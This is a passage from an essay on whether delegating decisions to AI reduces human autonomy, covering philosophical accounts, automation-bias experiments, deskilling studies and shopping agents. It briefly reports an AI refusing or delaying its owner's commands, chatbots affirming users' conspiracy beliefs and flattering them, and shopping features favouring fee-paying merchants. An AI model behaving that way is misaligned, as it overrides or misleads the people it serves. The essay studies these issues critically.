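and every decision that a machine gains is one that a person loses. The decisions would also have to count equally towards autonomy. Otherwise a person could hand over ten trivial decisions, gain one important one and come out ahead.

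Letting a machine make a particular decision does take that decision away from a person. Formosa's example is Corti, a system that analyses the speech and breathing of people who call the emergency services and tells the call handler whether a heart attack is likely. The handler decides whether to send an ambulance. If the service let Corti decide instead, the handler would lose some authority at work but keep control over her own life. The caller, who has the most at stake, doesn't make the decision in either case. If Corti sent help to more of the people who needed it, some callers would survive and go on to make many more decisions of their own.

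Over a longer period, the number of decisions open to a person can grow. Formosa describes Sally, an elderly woman who cannot move around by herself and would like tea while she reads her novel. A remote-controlled robot could fetch it, but she would have to put the book down to steer. A robot that finds its own way lets her have the tea and keep reading. The second robot has more autonomy than the first, and Sally has more autonomy when she uses it, so giving a machine more autonomy does not always leave people with less.

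Delegation can also remove options. In another of Formosa's examples, a robot decides whether to tell its owner about an incoming phone call, based on its own estimate of the caller's importance. If it doesn't tell her, she cannot choose to answer, and she may not realise that she has missed a call. Unlike Sally's robot, which takes over the means to something she has decided she wants, this one takes over part of the decision about whom its owner talks to.

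### Formosa's three benefits and five harms

Formosa writes about social robots, which people interact with as if they were social beings, though many of his points apply to AI in general. He describes three ways these robots could improve human autonomy.

The first is to give people more valuable ends to pursue, as Sally's robot does. Formosa adds the case of Sam, a businessman whose robot picks his shirt and orders his taxi so he has time to read some documents before a meeting. Sam's gain is less secure than Sally's. If his employer notices the free time and fills it with another meeting, Sam will have given up some small choices and gained nothing.

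Robots could also improve what Formosa calls autonomy competencies, the skills and attitudes people need to govern themselves, such as critical reflection and trust in their own judgement. A robot might give its owner more time to practise them, or build her confidence by encouraging her. The evidence is thin. Formosa cites a review of social robots for older adults that found few high-quality studies and some signs of reduced anxiety, agitation and loneliness. He, not the review, suggests that these effects would raise self-esteem, and with it autonomy.

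The remaining benefit is more authentic choices. A robot could discuss choices with its owner, point out a likely bias, or delay a serious command when it detects that the owner is overcome by emotion. Formosa prefers nudges that prompt people to reflect over those that bypass reflection, such as placing a product at eye level. The delayed command is a harder case than he allows, because the robot goes beyond prompting and temporarily refuses to do what its owner has told it to do.

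Three of his five harms reverse these benefits. People may achieve fewer valuable ends themselves if robots make their important decisions, their competencies may weaken from lack of use, and their choices may become less authentic if a robot watches or manipulates them. The fourth harm is that people's autonomy becomes more vulnerable. A faulty software update could leave Sally without her tea, and people who cannot afford a robot would miss the benefits. The fifth is disrespect. A robot that uses its owner's depression to sell her an upgrade treats her as a mere means, which is wrong even if she doesn't buy it.

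Only the first two harms clearly tend to grow as machines do more by themselves, because their owners then make fewer decisions and get less practice. A remote-controlled robot with a camera can still spy on its owner, and one that follows a fixed script can still manipulate her. Sally would be just as vulnerable to a breakdown if she steered her robot by hand. Formosa's list therefore partly supports the trade-off claim, mainly where machines take over decisions or skills that matter to the person.

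Formosa and Prunkl disagree about such decisions. Suppose a parent lets a robot choose her child's school, knowing how it works and under no pressure. By Prunkl's standard, she has not given up autonomy. Formosa thinks she has lost some, even though she chose this freely, because she has less control over an important part of her life. He adds that there may be good reasons to accept this loss.

Prunkl and Formosa are partly answering different questions. Prunkl asks whether the person delegated autonomously, and Formosa asks how much of their life the person still directs afterwards. The parent delegated autonomously, but she did not choose the school. I think Formosa's argument is stronger here, because the parent still lost control over that choice, even though her consent makes the loss legitimate.

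The loss depends on how much a decision rests on personal values, as well as on its importance. A patient leaves life-and-death decisions to her surgeon during an operation, and few people would call her less autonomous for it. She decided whether to have the operation and what she hoped to gain from it, while the surgeon's decisions mostly depend on medical skill. Choosing a school depends much more on what the parent values, such as strict discipline or a place near the child's friends. The robot could draw up a shortlist without reducing the parent's autonomy much if she had told it what she cared about and could still consider other schools.

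### What respect for autonomy requires

Laitinen and Sahlgren think that a shopping agent that manipulates its user has not literally failed to respect her autonomy, because only moral agents have duties and current AI systems are not moral agents. But people do hold machines to standards, which Laitinen and Sahlgren call "ought-to-be norms". A clock ought to show the right time, and one that doesn't is faulty, though it has not neglected a duty. Similarly, an AI system ought to be such that it does not obstruct human autonomy, and designers, sellers, users and legislators have the duty to make it so.

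To find out what a system ought to be like, they ask what a person in its place would owe to those affected. A friend who shops for someone should not secretly take commission, so a shopping agent ought not to favour products because of hidden payments. They apply this method to eight forms of disrespect:

- interfering directly with what someone does
- coercing them
- manipulating or deceiving them
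- nudging them in ways that one could not openly admit
- deciding for them what is best for them
- letting them defer to others instead of forming their own judgement
- treating them as incapable of running their own lives
- ignoring how they define themselves

A system with very little autonomy can violate some of these norms. Laitinen and Sahlgren's examples include a phone that fails to recognise its owner's face and locks her out. A more capable system, such as a music service that suggests songs, can satisfy them. It does not coerce listeners, since they can ignore the suggestions. The same kind of system may be worse for a gaming addict who is trying to stop. It learns from his clicks, which show that he wants to play but not that he wants to be rid of that desire. Laitinen and Sahlgren suggest giving users an option such as "do not show me this kind of content".

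Laitinen and Sahlgren's norm about deference goes further than Prunkl's test because they think full autonomy includes exercising it. Someone who could judge for herself but always follows her assistant's advice, even willingly, is not fully autonomous. This norm can conflict with the one against deciding what is best for people. If Sarah has decided that she does not care about yoghurt, an agent that made her compare six brands would be overriding her view of how to spend her time. To resolve such conflicts, Laitinen and Sahlgren borrow the philosopher Charles Taylor's point that restricting someone's religion is a serious matter, while making her stop at a red light hardly affects her autonomy. On that view, a system should discourage people from deferring to it about their choice of career but not about yoghurt.

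### When delegation preserves autonomy

Delegating a decision to a machine preserves a person's autonomy when five conditions hold:

1. She chose to delegate, and nobody took away her other options to make her do it.
2. She knows roughly how the machine chooses and whose interests it serves.
3. She can change its instructions or stop it in time to make a difference, except where she has set a limit for herself.
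4. She could still manage without it, through her own skill or with other help.
5. She continues to make the important choices that depend on her own values.

Most of these conditions come in degrees, and a person may want different limits for each task. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) judged separately how much work an AI should do, how closely people should stay involved, how far the AI should lead, and who should have the final say. A stop button alone doesn't meet the third condition, because people may not question a machine's choice even when they have the right to.

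The five conditions protect only the person who delegates. A bank can meet all of them when it hands its loan decisions to a program, while an applicant who had no say loses the chance to buy a house. Prunkl notes a similar ambiguity in the decide-to-delegate model, which does not specify which humans should decide. The applicant cannot cancel the bank's arrangement. Laitinen and Sahlgren draw on work by Rubel and colleagues to argue that she may still have a claim to know how the program works, especially if that would help her challenge the decision or improve her next application.

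## Does a person who has the final say still make the decision?

A bank that doesn't want a program to decide its loans can have the program recommend approving or refusing each application and leave the decision to a loan officer. Companies outside banking make similar arrangements. Amazon has reportedly told less experienced engineers to get a senior colleague's approval for changes they make with AI, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*.

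A loan officer who reviews a program's recommendations formally makes every decision, because no application goes through until she clicks a button. An AI agent that acts without asking gives its user no chance to approve or refuse. But the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model also has the right to decide, and she mostly approves what her subordinate proposes. One way to test whether the officer is doing the same is to ask if she would have accepted the opposite recommendation for the same application. If so, her judgement made no difference to the outcome.

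### Raz on following someone else's judgement

People sometimes have good reason to act on a recommendation without weighing the case themselves. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz gave an influential account of when this is justified. His subject was authority, which he explained through the example of an arbitrator. Suppose two neighbours cannot agree where to put a fence and ask a surveyor to decide.

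The surveyor should base her decision on reasons that already apply to the neighbours, such as the old boundary and the cost of the work. Raz calls this the dependence thesis. Once she has decided, the neighbours should put the fence where she says and stop acting on their own views about the boundary and the cost. Raz calls this the pre-emption thesis. She has already considered those reasons, so a neighbour who weighed them again alongside her decision would count them twice. The neighbours may still think she got it wrong, and say so, as long as they build the fence where she says.

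The normal justification thesis explains why anyone should accept such an arrangement. Normally, a person has legitimate authority over others if they would comply better with the reasons that apply to them by treating her directives as binding than by relying on their own judgement. Raz adds that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for oneself. A matchmaker might find people more compatible partners than they would find themselves, but most people would still rather choose.

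The loan officer's reasons include how likely an applicant is to repay and whether the bank treats similar applicants alike. If she complies better with these reasons by following the program, Raz's account suggests that she should follow it and set her own assessment aside. But then she hasn't decided whether this applicant should get a loan. She, or more likely her manager, has decided to rely on the program. A bank that told a refused applicant "one of our staff made the decision" would mislead him, even if relying on the program were the best policy.

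### Could a program qualify as an authority?

A program easily meets some of Raz's conditions for authority. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) describes two practical ones: an authority must be able to communicate its directives, and people must be able to tell what a directive requires without reweighing the reasons for it. A program that displays the word "refuse" on a screen meets both.

It is less clear whether "refuse" is a directive. Cyr's *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority* (2019) distinguishes practical authority, which gives people reasons to act, from theoretical authority, which gives them reasons to believe. A weather forecaster has theoretical authority about rain but cannot order anyone to carry an umbrella. A program that estimates an applicant's risk of default resembles the forecaster. As McMyler explains, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski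 extended Raz's idea to belief, so that an expert's view can replace a layperson's own reasons for believing something. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI systems, based on their track record. It argues that if a system is reliably right more often than its user, her best way to reach a correct view is to adopt its answer in place of her own reasoning.

Suppose the program decides 95 applications in 100 correctly, and the officer, working alone, 85. If she follows the program except on ten randomly chosen applications, which she decides herself, she will get about 94 right instead of 95. Her judgement helps only if she can pick out the cases where she is more reliable than the program, such as an application with a handwritten letter that it could not read. This favours a weaker kind of deference, which Quigley defends for obedience to the state. He argues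 that an automatic but defeasible habit of obeying would probably lead to better outcomes than excluding one's own reasons altogether. An officer with such a habit would usually follow the program without much thought, but would stop when something looked wrong.

Opacity is an obstacle even to this limited trust. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani examines the view that people are justified in following an authority only if they can know that it is legitimate. If the program had a good record, the officer could know this without understanding its calculations. But the bank's record has a large gap, because the bank learns which approved borrowers failed to repay and never learns which refused applicants would have repaid. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) contrasts such systems with medicine. Patients in a good health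 service can reasonably trust their doctors without monitoring each decision, partly because doctors' interests match theirs. Organisations that exercise power through computer systems often cannot offer the same grounds.

A program also cannot be held responsible for its advice, whereas a human adviser has a reason to be careful because she may have to explain herself or apologise, and could lose her licence. The bank can hold the program's vendor to a contract, but the vendor's staff will never have seen the application.

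Even a transparent program with an excellent record would have no right to command. Stephen Darwall, whose view of moral obligation Battaglia uses, argues against Raz that a person may do better by following an expert without owing the expert obedience. Someone who ignores a brilliant financial adviser may be foolish but hasn't wronged the adviser. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) similarly argues that the people who exercise power in an institution must have the authority to do so, even if someone else would do it better, because otherwise the institution's members are not collectively self-determining. The officer may therefore have good reason to follow the program on most applications, but still holds the authority and has to notice when following it is no longer justified.

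### From automation bias to cognitive surrender

People who have the final say often fail to notice a machine's mistakes. Psychologists have studied automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on machines, since the 1990s, at first mainly in aviation. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka distinguished errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out, from errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence. In a 1999 experiment on simulated flying, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found both errors, and people with a reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at monitoring than people with no aid. The Straits Times mentions later cases outside aviation, including drivers who followed their navigation systems into rivers and students who followed a robot away from the fire exits in a simulated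 emergency.

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) at Volvo Cars tested whether instructions and reminders could prevent such failures. They had 106 people drive on a test track in cars with highly reliable automation, which the drivers had to supervise. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the automation did not avoid. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) still crashed while looking at the object, including drivers who had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. The researchers concluded that these drivers saw the object but did not understand that they needed to act, because they expected the car to deal with it.

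People also accept wrong answers at a desk, where they have more time to react than a driver does. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people short problems in which the intuitive answer is wrong. In a well-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot, which Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some problems and the intuitive wrong answer to others, each with a short, confident explanation.

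In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had access to the chatbot. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed right answers 92.7 per cent of the time and wrong ones 79.8 per cent of the time. People working alone solved 45.8 per cent of the problems. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to give right answers and 31.5 per cent when it was set to give wrong ones. People with the chatbot were also more confident, at 77 points out of 100 compared with 65 for those working alone. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting the machine's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where the person hands over one step but is still thinking about the problem.

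The same figures also support a more favourable view of the chatbot. It was wrong about half the time, yet people with access to it solved about 51 per cent of the problems overall, more than those without it. If people followed it equally readily however often it was right, a chatbot that was right only 37 per cent of the time would still have raised the average score slightly. The word "surrender" doesn't fit a habit that improved people's results very well. The word also describes a state of mind that Shaw and Nave inferred from answers, and some participants may have consulted the chatbot only after thinking hard and getting stuck.

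In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people, in five experiments, about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong, so following its advice would rarely produce a right answer. Participants could always decline to answer. In one experiment, people without AI declined 44 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for people who could ask it. In another, access to AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 points out of 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28 to 10 per cent. Paying participants for right answers and charging them for wrong ones made them consult the AI less and answer more accurately, but they still rarely declined to answer. Similarly, the loan officer can send a doubtful application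 to a colleague instead of approving or rejecting it, and a recommendation on the screen may make her less likely to do so.

### Errors without warning signs

Buijsman and colleagues, who study autonomy within a particular area of skill, offer a reason why even diligent users might miss an AI system's errors. Most tools show when they are failing. A cracked shovel looks and feels wrong, and a radiologist can see that a patient has stopped holding his breath during a scan and that the image will be unreliable. They argue that AI systems usually lack such signals, since a wrong output looks just like a right one. Users know roughly how reliable a system is overall, but not when to doubt it.

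They see this as a loss of autonomy as well as accuracy. A skilled person uses feelings of doubt or certainty to judge when to slow down and think. If the loan officer feels equally sure about every recommendation, she cannot track whether her decisions serve her own aims, such as treating applicants fairly. Someone who can't tell good outputs from bad may also reject good advice and trust only herself.

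A follow-up to the Volvo experiments suggests that a signal can help a great deal. Pipkorn (2022), in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, reports that nobody crashed when the car asked the driver to take over before the same kind of event. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the signal, because these drivers also didn't have to supervise the car, only to respond when asked. That difference may itself matter, since *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* points out that people are poor at staying vigilant over automation even for short periods.

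Feedback can partly replace a warning. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI assistant that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that was always right persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and the one that was always wrong 21 per cent. Without feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for the one that was always right. A loan officer waits months or years to find out whether an approved loan was a good decision, and she gets no feedback on a loan she refused.

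### Eighteen seconds per decision

Suppose the program sends the officer 200 recommendations an hour, and ten of them are wrong. She has 18 seconds for each, including the time it takes to open the file. Suppose also that a proper check, in which she compares the form with the payslips and bank statements, takes three minutes and always finds the error. Checking all 200 would take ten hours, so the bank would need ten officers to keep up.

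The loan officer can properly check 20 of the 200 applications an hour on her own if she approves the other 180 unread. If she picks the 20 at random, she will find one of the ten errors on average. Or she can skim all 200, at 18 seconds each. Nobody has measured how well loan officers review an application in that time, but Shaw and Nave's experiments give a rough idea of how people treat right and wrong advice.

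| How she works | Errors caught, out of 10 | Right recommendations overturned, out of 190 | Wrong decisions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Checks 20 at random, accepts the rest | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Skims all, overriding as often as in Shaw and Nave's first experiment | 2 | 14 | 22 |
| Skims all, overriding as often as their participants with rewards and feedback | 4 | 15 | 21 |
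| Checks 20 that the program marks as doubtful, if these include 6 of the errors | 6 | 0 | 4 |

Skimming more than doubles the number of wrong decisions. She overrides only 7 per cent of the right recommendations, but there are 19 times as many right ones as wrong ones. Her overrides would do more good than harm only if she were more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. In the first experiment, participants were about three times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. In a later experiment, which paid people for correct answers and told them after each problem whether they were right, participants were about five times as likely to do so.

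The calculation probably exaggerates the damage. The chatbot in the experiments was wrong half the time, and an officer who knew that her program was right 95 per cent of the time would presumably override it less often. But the participants did not have to rush. When Shaw and Nave gave people 30 seconds per problem, the share of problems they solved without help fell from 47 to 33 per cent.

A more accurate program makes the reviewer's task harder. If it made two errors in 200 recommendations instead of ten, the officer would need to be 99 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one, and she would see so few errors that she might stop looking for them. This is a strong argument against having someone glance at everything. The approach in the last row of the table is more promising, but it works only if the program can identify its doubtful recommendations. Buijsman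 and colleagues warn that AI systems can assign high confidence to wrong answers, and measuring their uncertainty is still difficult.

The bank may keep the officer for other reasons, such as showing a regulator that a person approved each loan. She could then take the blame for errors she had no time to find. Military officers who approve targets may also have too little time to find errors when software shortens the process to minutes or seconds.

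### Skills and values over time

People who review an AI's work may also become less able to do that work themselves. Buijsman and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which financial professionals reported that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers' data and about how to do their tasks without it. In another study, students who had used an AI tool to comment on one another's work wrote shorter and more generic comments once they no longer had the tool.

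The best-known evidence for such deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Software can mark possible growths on the screen, and the doctor decides what to remove. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared doctors' unaided performance before and after four Polish centres introduced such software. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the study covered 19 experienced doctors and 1,443 procedures done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after. The review also reports that the study wasn't randomised, so differences between patients or seasonal changes might explain some of the drop.

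A later Norwegian trial found no such drop. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before they used the software, while they used it and after they lost it. They measured the share of patients in whom a doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres. For the seven less experienced doctors, this share rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the software and was 36.3 per cent afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, the final rate was about the same as at the start. For the six experienced doctors, the share stayed at about 27 to 28 per cent throughout.

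The Norwegian trial is somewhat better evidence, because Pedersen and colleagues planned the comparison in advance and followed each doctor for longer. Its results are hard to reconcile with a loss as large as the Polish estimate. But the trial had few doctors, had no comparison group that never used the software, and did not count the smallest growths, which software most helps doctors find. Deskilling in colonoscopy is therefore possible but not established.

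The benefit is clearer while the software is running. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that several randomised trials found that doctors detect more adenomas with AI, though nobody yet knows whether this saves lives. It also notes a 39 per cent increase in the removal of a type of growth that may not need removing. Doctors can also trust the software too little. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* warns that some become reluctant to act on its output after seeing it make mistakes. If a doctor ignores a correct warning, the patient gains nothing from a human having made the decision.

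Buijsman and colleagues accept that losing a skill can be a fair exchange, as when a programmer writes better code with an AI assistant than she ever wrote alone. They worry more about decisions and values. Working with an AI system can gradually change what a professional cares about in her work without her noticing. For example, a loan officer may start out giving weight to people's explanations for a missed payment. After years of seeing a score before she reads the explanation, she may come to think good lending means matching the score.

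Changing her mind isn't in itself a loss of autonomy, since she may have learned that the explanations predict very little. On Christman's account, whether she has lost autonomy depends on whether she would have resisted the change if she had seen how it was happening. Buijsman and colleagues recommend adding some friction and giving professionals time to reflect on their practice. The bank could, for instance, have the officer write down her own view of a few applications each day before she sees their scores.

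### Disempowerment in chatbot conversations

Chatbot users choose to ask for advice, often about their own lives, and can ignore it. Nobody assigns them to review it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for signs that such conversations weaken people's control over their lives. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

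They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are false, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. Deferring to someone does not count by itself, and neither does losing a skill such as navigating by the stars. Because a transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. An AI model rated each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe" on three questions: whether the chatbot could distort the user's picture of reality, whether she was leaving moral judgements to it, and whether she was handing over actions that ought to express her values.

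Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, potential distortion of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In many of these the chatbot confirmed what the user already believed, for instance that relatives and government agencies were conspiring against him. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent of those about health, but less than 1 per cent of those about software. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and seemed to send the chatbot's messages word for word. Some later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

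Such a user has the final say over every message because she presses "send". Nobody hurries her, so she would have more time than the loan officer to notice that a message did not sound like her. Yet users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than they did to conversations on average. A company that trains its chatbot on such ratings could unintentionally make the problem worse.

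These figures are hard to interpret as a measure of harm. Signs that a user had acted on a distorted belief or against their values appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, though people who regret a message may never return to tell the chatbot. The AI model that rated the conversations usually came within one level of a human rater, but on a four-level scale that leaves room for error. Sharma and colleagues also did not compare chatbots with other sources of advice, such as friends, who can also dictate someone's text messages.

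### Algorithmic paternalism

Some systems steer people for their own good. Paternalism means limiting someone's freedom without her consent to benefit her. In *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism*, Hofmann (2026) argues that AI systems can practise every traditional kind. Weak paternalism means interfering with how a person pursues her goals, while strong paternalism means overriding the goals themselves because they seem mistaken. Soft paternalism means checking that she understands the choice and is making it freely. Hard paternalism means restricting her even when both are true. Libertarian paternalism means leaving all her options open but arranging them so that she will probably pick the one that is good for her.

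A bank's lending program could practise any of these kinds of paternalism. Asking an applicant to confirm that she has understood the interest rate would be soft paternalism, and listing the smallest loan first would be libertarian paternalism. Refusing her a loan she could repay, because the repayments would leave her with less to live on than the program's designers thought wise, would be hard paternalism. The refusal would also be strong paternalism if she wanted the money for a wedding and was refused on the view that weddings aren't worth the money.

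Hofmann thinks algorithmic paternalism differs from the older kind because it has no "pater", meaning no intentional agent whom people can question or hold accountable. He also asks how anyone could know that a system restricts people in their own interest rather than its provider's. That question affects several of his examples. Advertising luxury goods to people who are anxious about their status is manipulation, and a hospital schedule that shortens consultations to fit in more patients serves the hospital. Each is paternalism only if someone means to benefit the people affected. He leaves open whether any particular case of algorithmic paternalism is good or bad, which he says depends on the context.

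A paternalistic decision by software often does have a "pater", but one who is out of sight. A chatbot that learned from users' ratings to flatter them may do so without anyone having intended it, but somebody at the bank or its vendor chose how much money the loan program should leave an applicant to live on. A loan officer who accepts the program's refusal after 18 seconds probably hasn't asked whether this applicant needs protecting. The applicant is more likely to get a real answer from whoever set the limit, if the bank will say who that was.

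## What do people give up when an AI agent acts for them?

A loan officer who follows a program's recommendation still has to approve the loan herself, but a personal AI agent can carry out what it recommends. OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, both launched in September 2026, can search shops, write emails, make bookings and keep working after their users have closed the app. They can also begin a task that nobody gave them. Infobae's *ChatGPT Plus sumó un asistente de IA que vigila facturas y precios* (2026) gives OpenAI's example of a television whose price falls by $300 a few weeks after the user bought it. A Dot can notice the drop, look up the shop's price-matching policy and draft a refund request, which it sends only if the user agrees.

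That user gives up almost nothing, because she would probably never have checked the price again. An ordinary purchase involves more choices, and the agent makes some of them without the user realising it.

### From instruction to payment

Suppose Nadia's washing machine breaks down. She tells her agent to find a reliable new one for under £450, then goes to work. In the evening the agent shows her one machine, with a price and a delivery date, and she approves the payment. She has spent about two minutes on the purchase.

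| Stage | Nadia's choices | The agent's choices | What may go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | To buy a new machine for under £450 | None, unless it suggested the purchase | A repair might have cost £60 |
| The options | None | Which shops and models to look at | Some shops block the agent |
| The criteria | The word "reliable" | What counts as reliable, and how much noise and running costs matter | The agent may favour shops where it can pay |
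| The means | Which accounts the agent may use | Which shop to buy from and what to tell the seller | The shop now has her phone number |
| The commitment | Whether to approve the payment | When to ask her and what to show her | She never saw the machines it rejected |

Nadia set the goal herself. She had told the agent to find a new machine, so it had no reason to ask whether a repair would do. When an agent makes its own suggestions, the user may not set the goal. Muse can turn a saved recipe into a shopping list, according to The Paypers' *Meta launches Muse AI agent with Stripe link checkout*. Someone who saved the recipe for its photograph might approve an order for ingredients she had never meant to buy.

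Other companies also limit the agent's options. TechCentral.ie's *Meta’s Muse will soon be able to complete purchases for users* reports that Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, is opening its checkout to Muse, but that Amazon blocks Muse from completing purchases, citing its terms of use and security risks. If Nadia's agent skips Amazon for that reason, she may not learn that the same machine was cheaper there.

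The criteria are harder still for a user to see. In September 2025 OpenAI launched an earlier checkout feature inside ChatGPT and charged merchants a small fee on each sale. OpenAI said that it did not favour these merchants' products in its results. But MacRumors' *You Can Now Buy Stuff Directly in ChatGPT* (2025) reports that when several merchants sold the same item, ChatGPT considered whether each had enabled the checkout, as well as price, quality and availability. OpenAI said this was to improve the user's experience. Many shoppers would prefer an easy checkout, but they would still want to know that OpenAI earned a fee on sales made through it.

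Companies best protect the user's control over final decisions, such as whether to pay. Meta says that Muse needs a separate approval for each purchase, even if the user has connected the shop and saved a payment method, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). Dots also require approval for each payment. This may change. Visa and OpenAI plan to let agents pay without a manual checkout every time, and users would set spending caps, restrict which merchants an agent can use and decide when it must ask for approval, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). Some agents already ask for approval less often. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent stops for approval before sensitive steps, while the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser goes ahead by itself once a user has started it.

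The retail consultant Barney Stacher, in Inside Retail's *Is Meta’s Muse the next big shopping tool?*, says that consumers want "less homework, with the final say". But most of the choices in the table are part of that homework. Nadia can refuse the machine on her screen, but she can't tell what she would have picked from a different list. She would keep more control if the agent showed her three machines and its reasons for choosing them, or asked about noise and running costs before searching.

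### What people say they would hand over

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, published in November 2026, surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. Each participant rated nine of 45 scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life. For each scenario, they said how much of the task an AI system should do if it could do all of it, from 0 for none to 4 for the entire task. The average was 2.40 for travel, 2.37 for communication and 1.51, the lowest, for mental health and emotional support. Participants wanted to hand over the entire task in 15 per cent of cases and none of it in 16 per cent.

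Participants wanted to hand over more to the agent when they trusted it, had already used AI for that task or expected to save money. They wanted to hand over less when they worried that life would become less exciting or fulfilling. Worry about privacy varied a good deal between areas of life, but it made no measurable difference to how much they wanted to hand over once the researchers allowed for the other factors.

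The researchers conclude that people often prefer "bounded autonomy", in which an agent does much of the work and a person keeps authority over the important steps. One participant wanted an agent to find appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". The evidence for this preference is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Participants described in their own words how an AI should do a task. In 48 per cent of usable answers, they wanted it to carry out the task or produce the result itself, and they explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision for a person in only 8.8 per cent. The question didn't mention approval, however, so some participants may have taken it for granted.

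The participants were also unusually friendly to AI. About 62 per cent had a positive attitude towards it, and more than half used language models at least once a day. The scenarios were imaginary, so no participant had to live with the result of delegating.

### What people do hand over

*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) classified every task that a random sample of 100,000 users gave to the Comet browser's agent between July and October 2025. The study counted only requests in which the agent took control of the browser or acted in another application, such as an email account. Most were ordinary tasks such as editing documents, summarising research and comparing products, and 55 per cent were for personal use.

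For shopping and travel, users asked the agent to search far more often than they asked it to buy or book. A single request could include both.

| Subject of the request | Included a search | Included a purchase or booking |
|---|---|---|
| Flights and transport | 93.4% | 9.5% |
| Lodging | 92.9% | 5.5% |
| Restaurants | 73.8% | 25.0% |
| Goods | 71.9% | Under 5% |
| Services | 54.5% | 20.2% |

These figures fit the idea that people want to make the final commitment themselves, especially when a mistake is expensive. A phone call can usually fix a wrong restaurant booking, while a wrong flight can cost hundreds of pounds. But people who shop without an agent also look at many more flights than they book, and Yang and colleagues did not compare them with agent users. Users may also have doubted that the agent could complete a booking correctly.

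The study has other limits. Comet was new, so its users were early adopters. Several of the researchers worked for Perplexity. An automated classifier sorted the requests, and its labels for individual tasks matched a checked sample 81 per cent of the time. The data also can't show what people did outside the browser, or which tasks they considered handing over but didn't.

Surveys of shoppers suggest a similar split between searching and paying. *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (PYMNTS, 2026) cites research in which 62 per cent of US consumers expected to shop with AI agents at least occasionally within two years. Yet *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports that most consumers say they don't trust AI enough to let it spend their money. Both findings can be true if people mainly expect an agent to do the searching.

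### How often users approve or interrupt

Programmers have used agents for longer than shoppers have. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* covers millions of interactions and includes data on how programmers supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run without approving its steps in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of steps compared with 5 per cent for new users.

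Anthropic interprets this as a shift from being "in the loop", approving each step, to being "on the loop", watching for trouble. Some of the difference could also arise because people who distrust the agent may stop using it long before their 750th session. Programmers can also often see what has gone wrong in code, whereas Nadia would struggle to notice that her agent had misjudged a washing machine.

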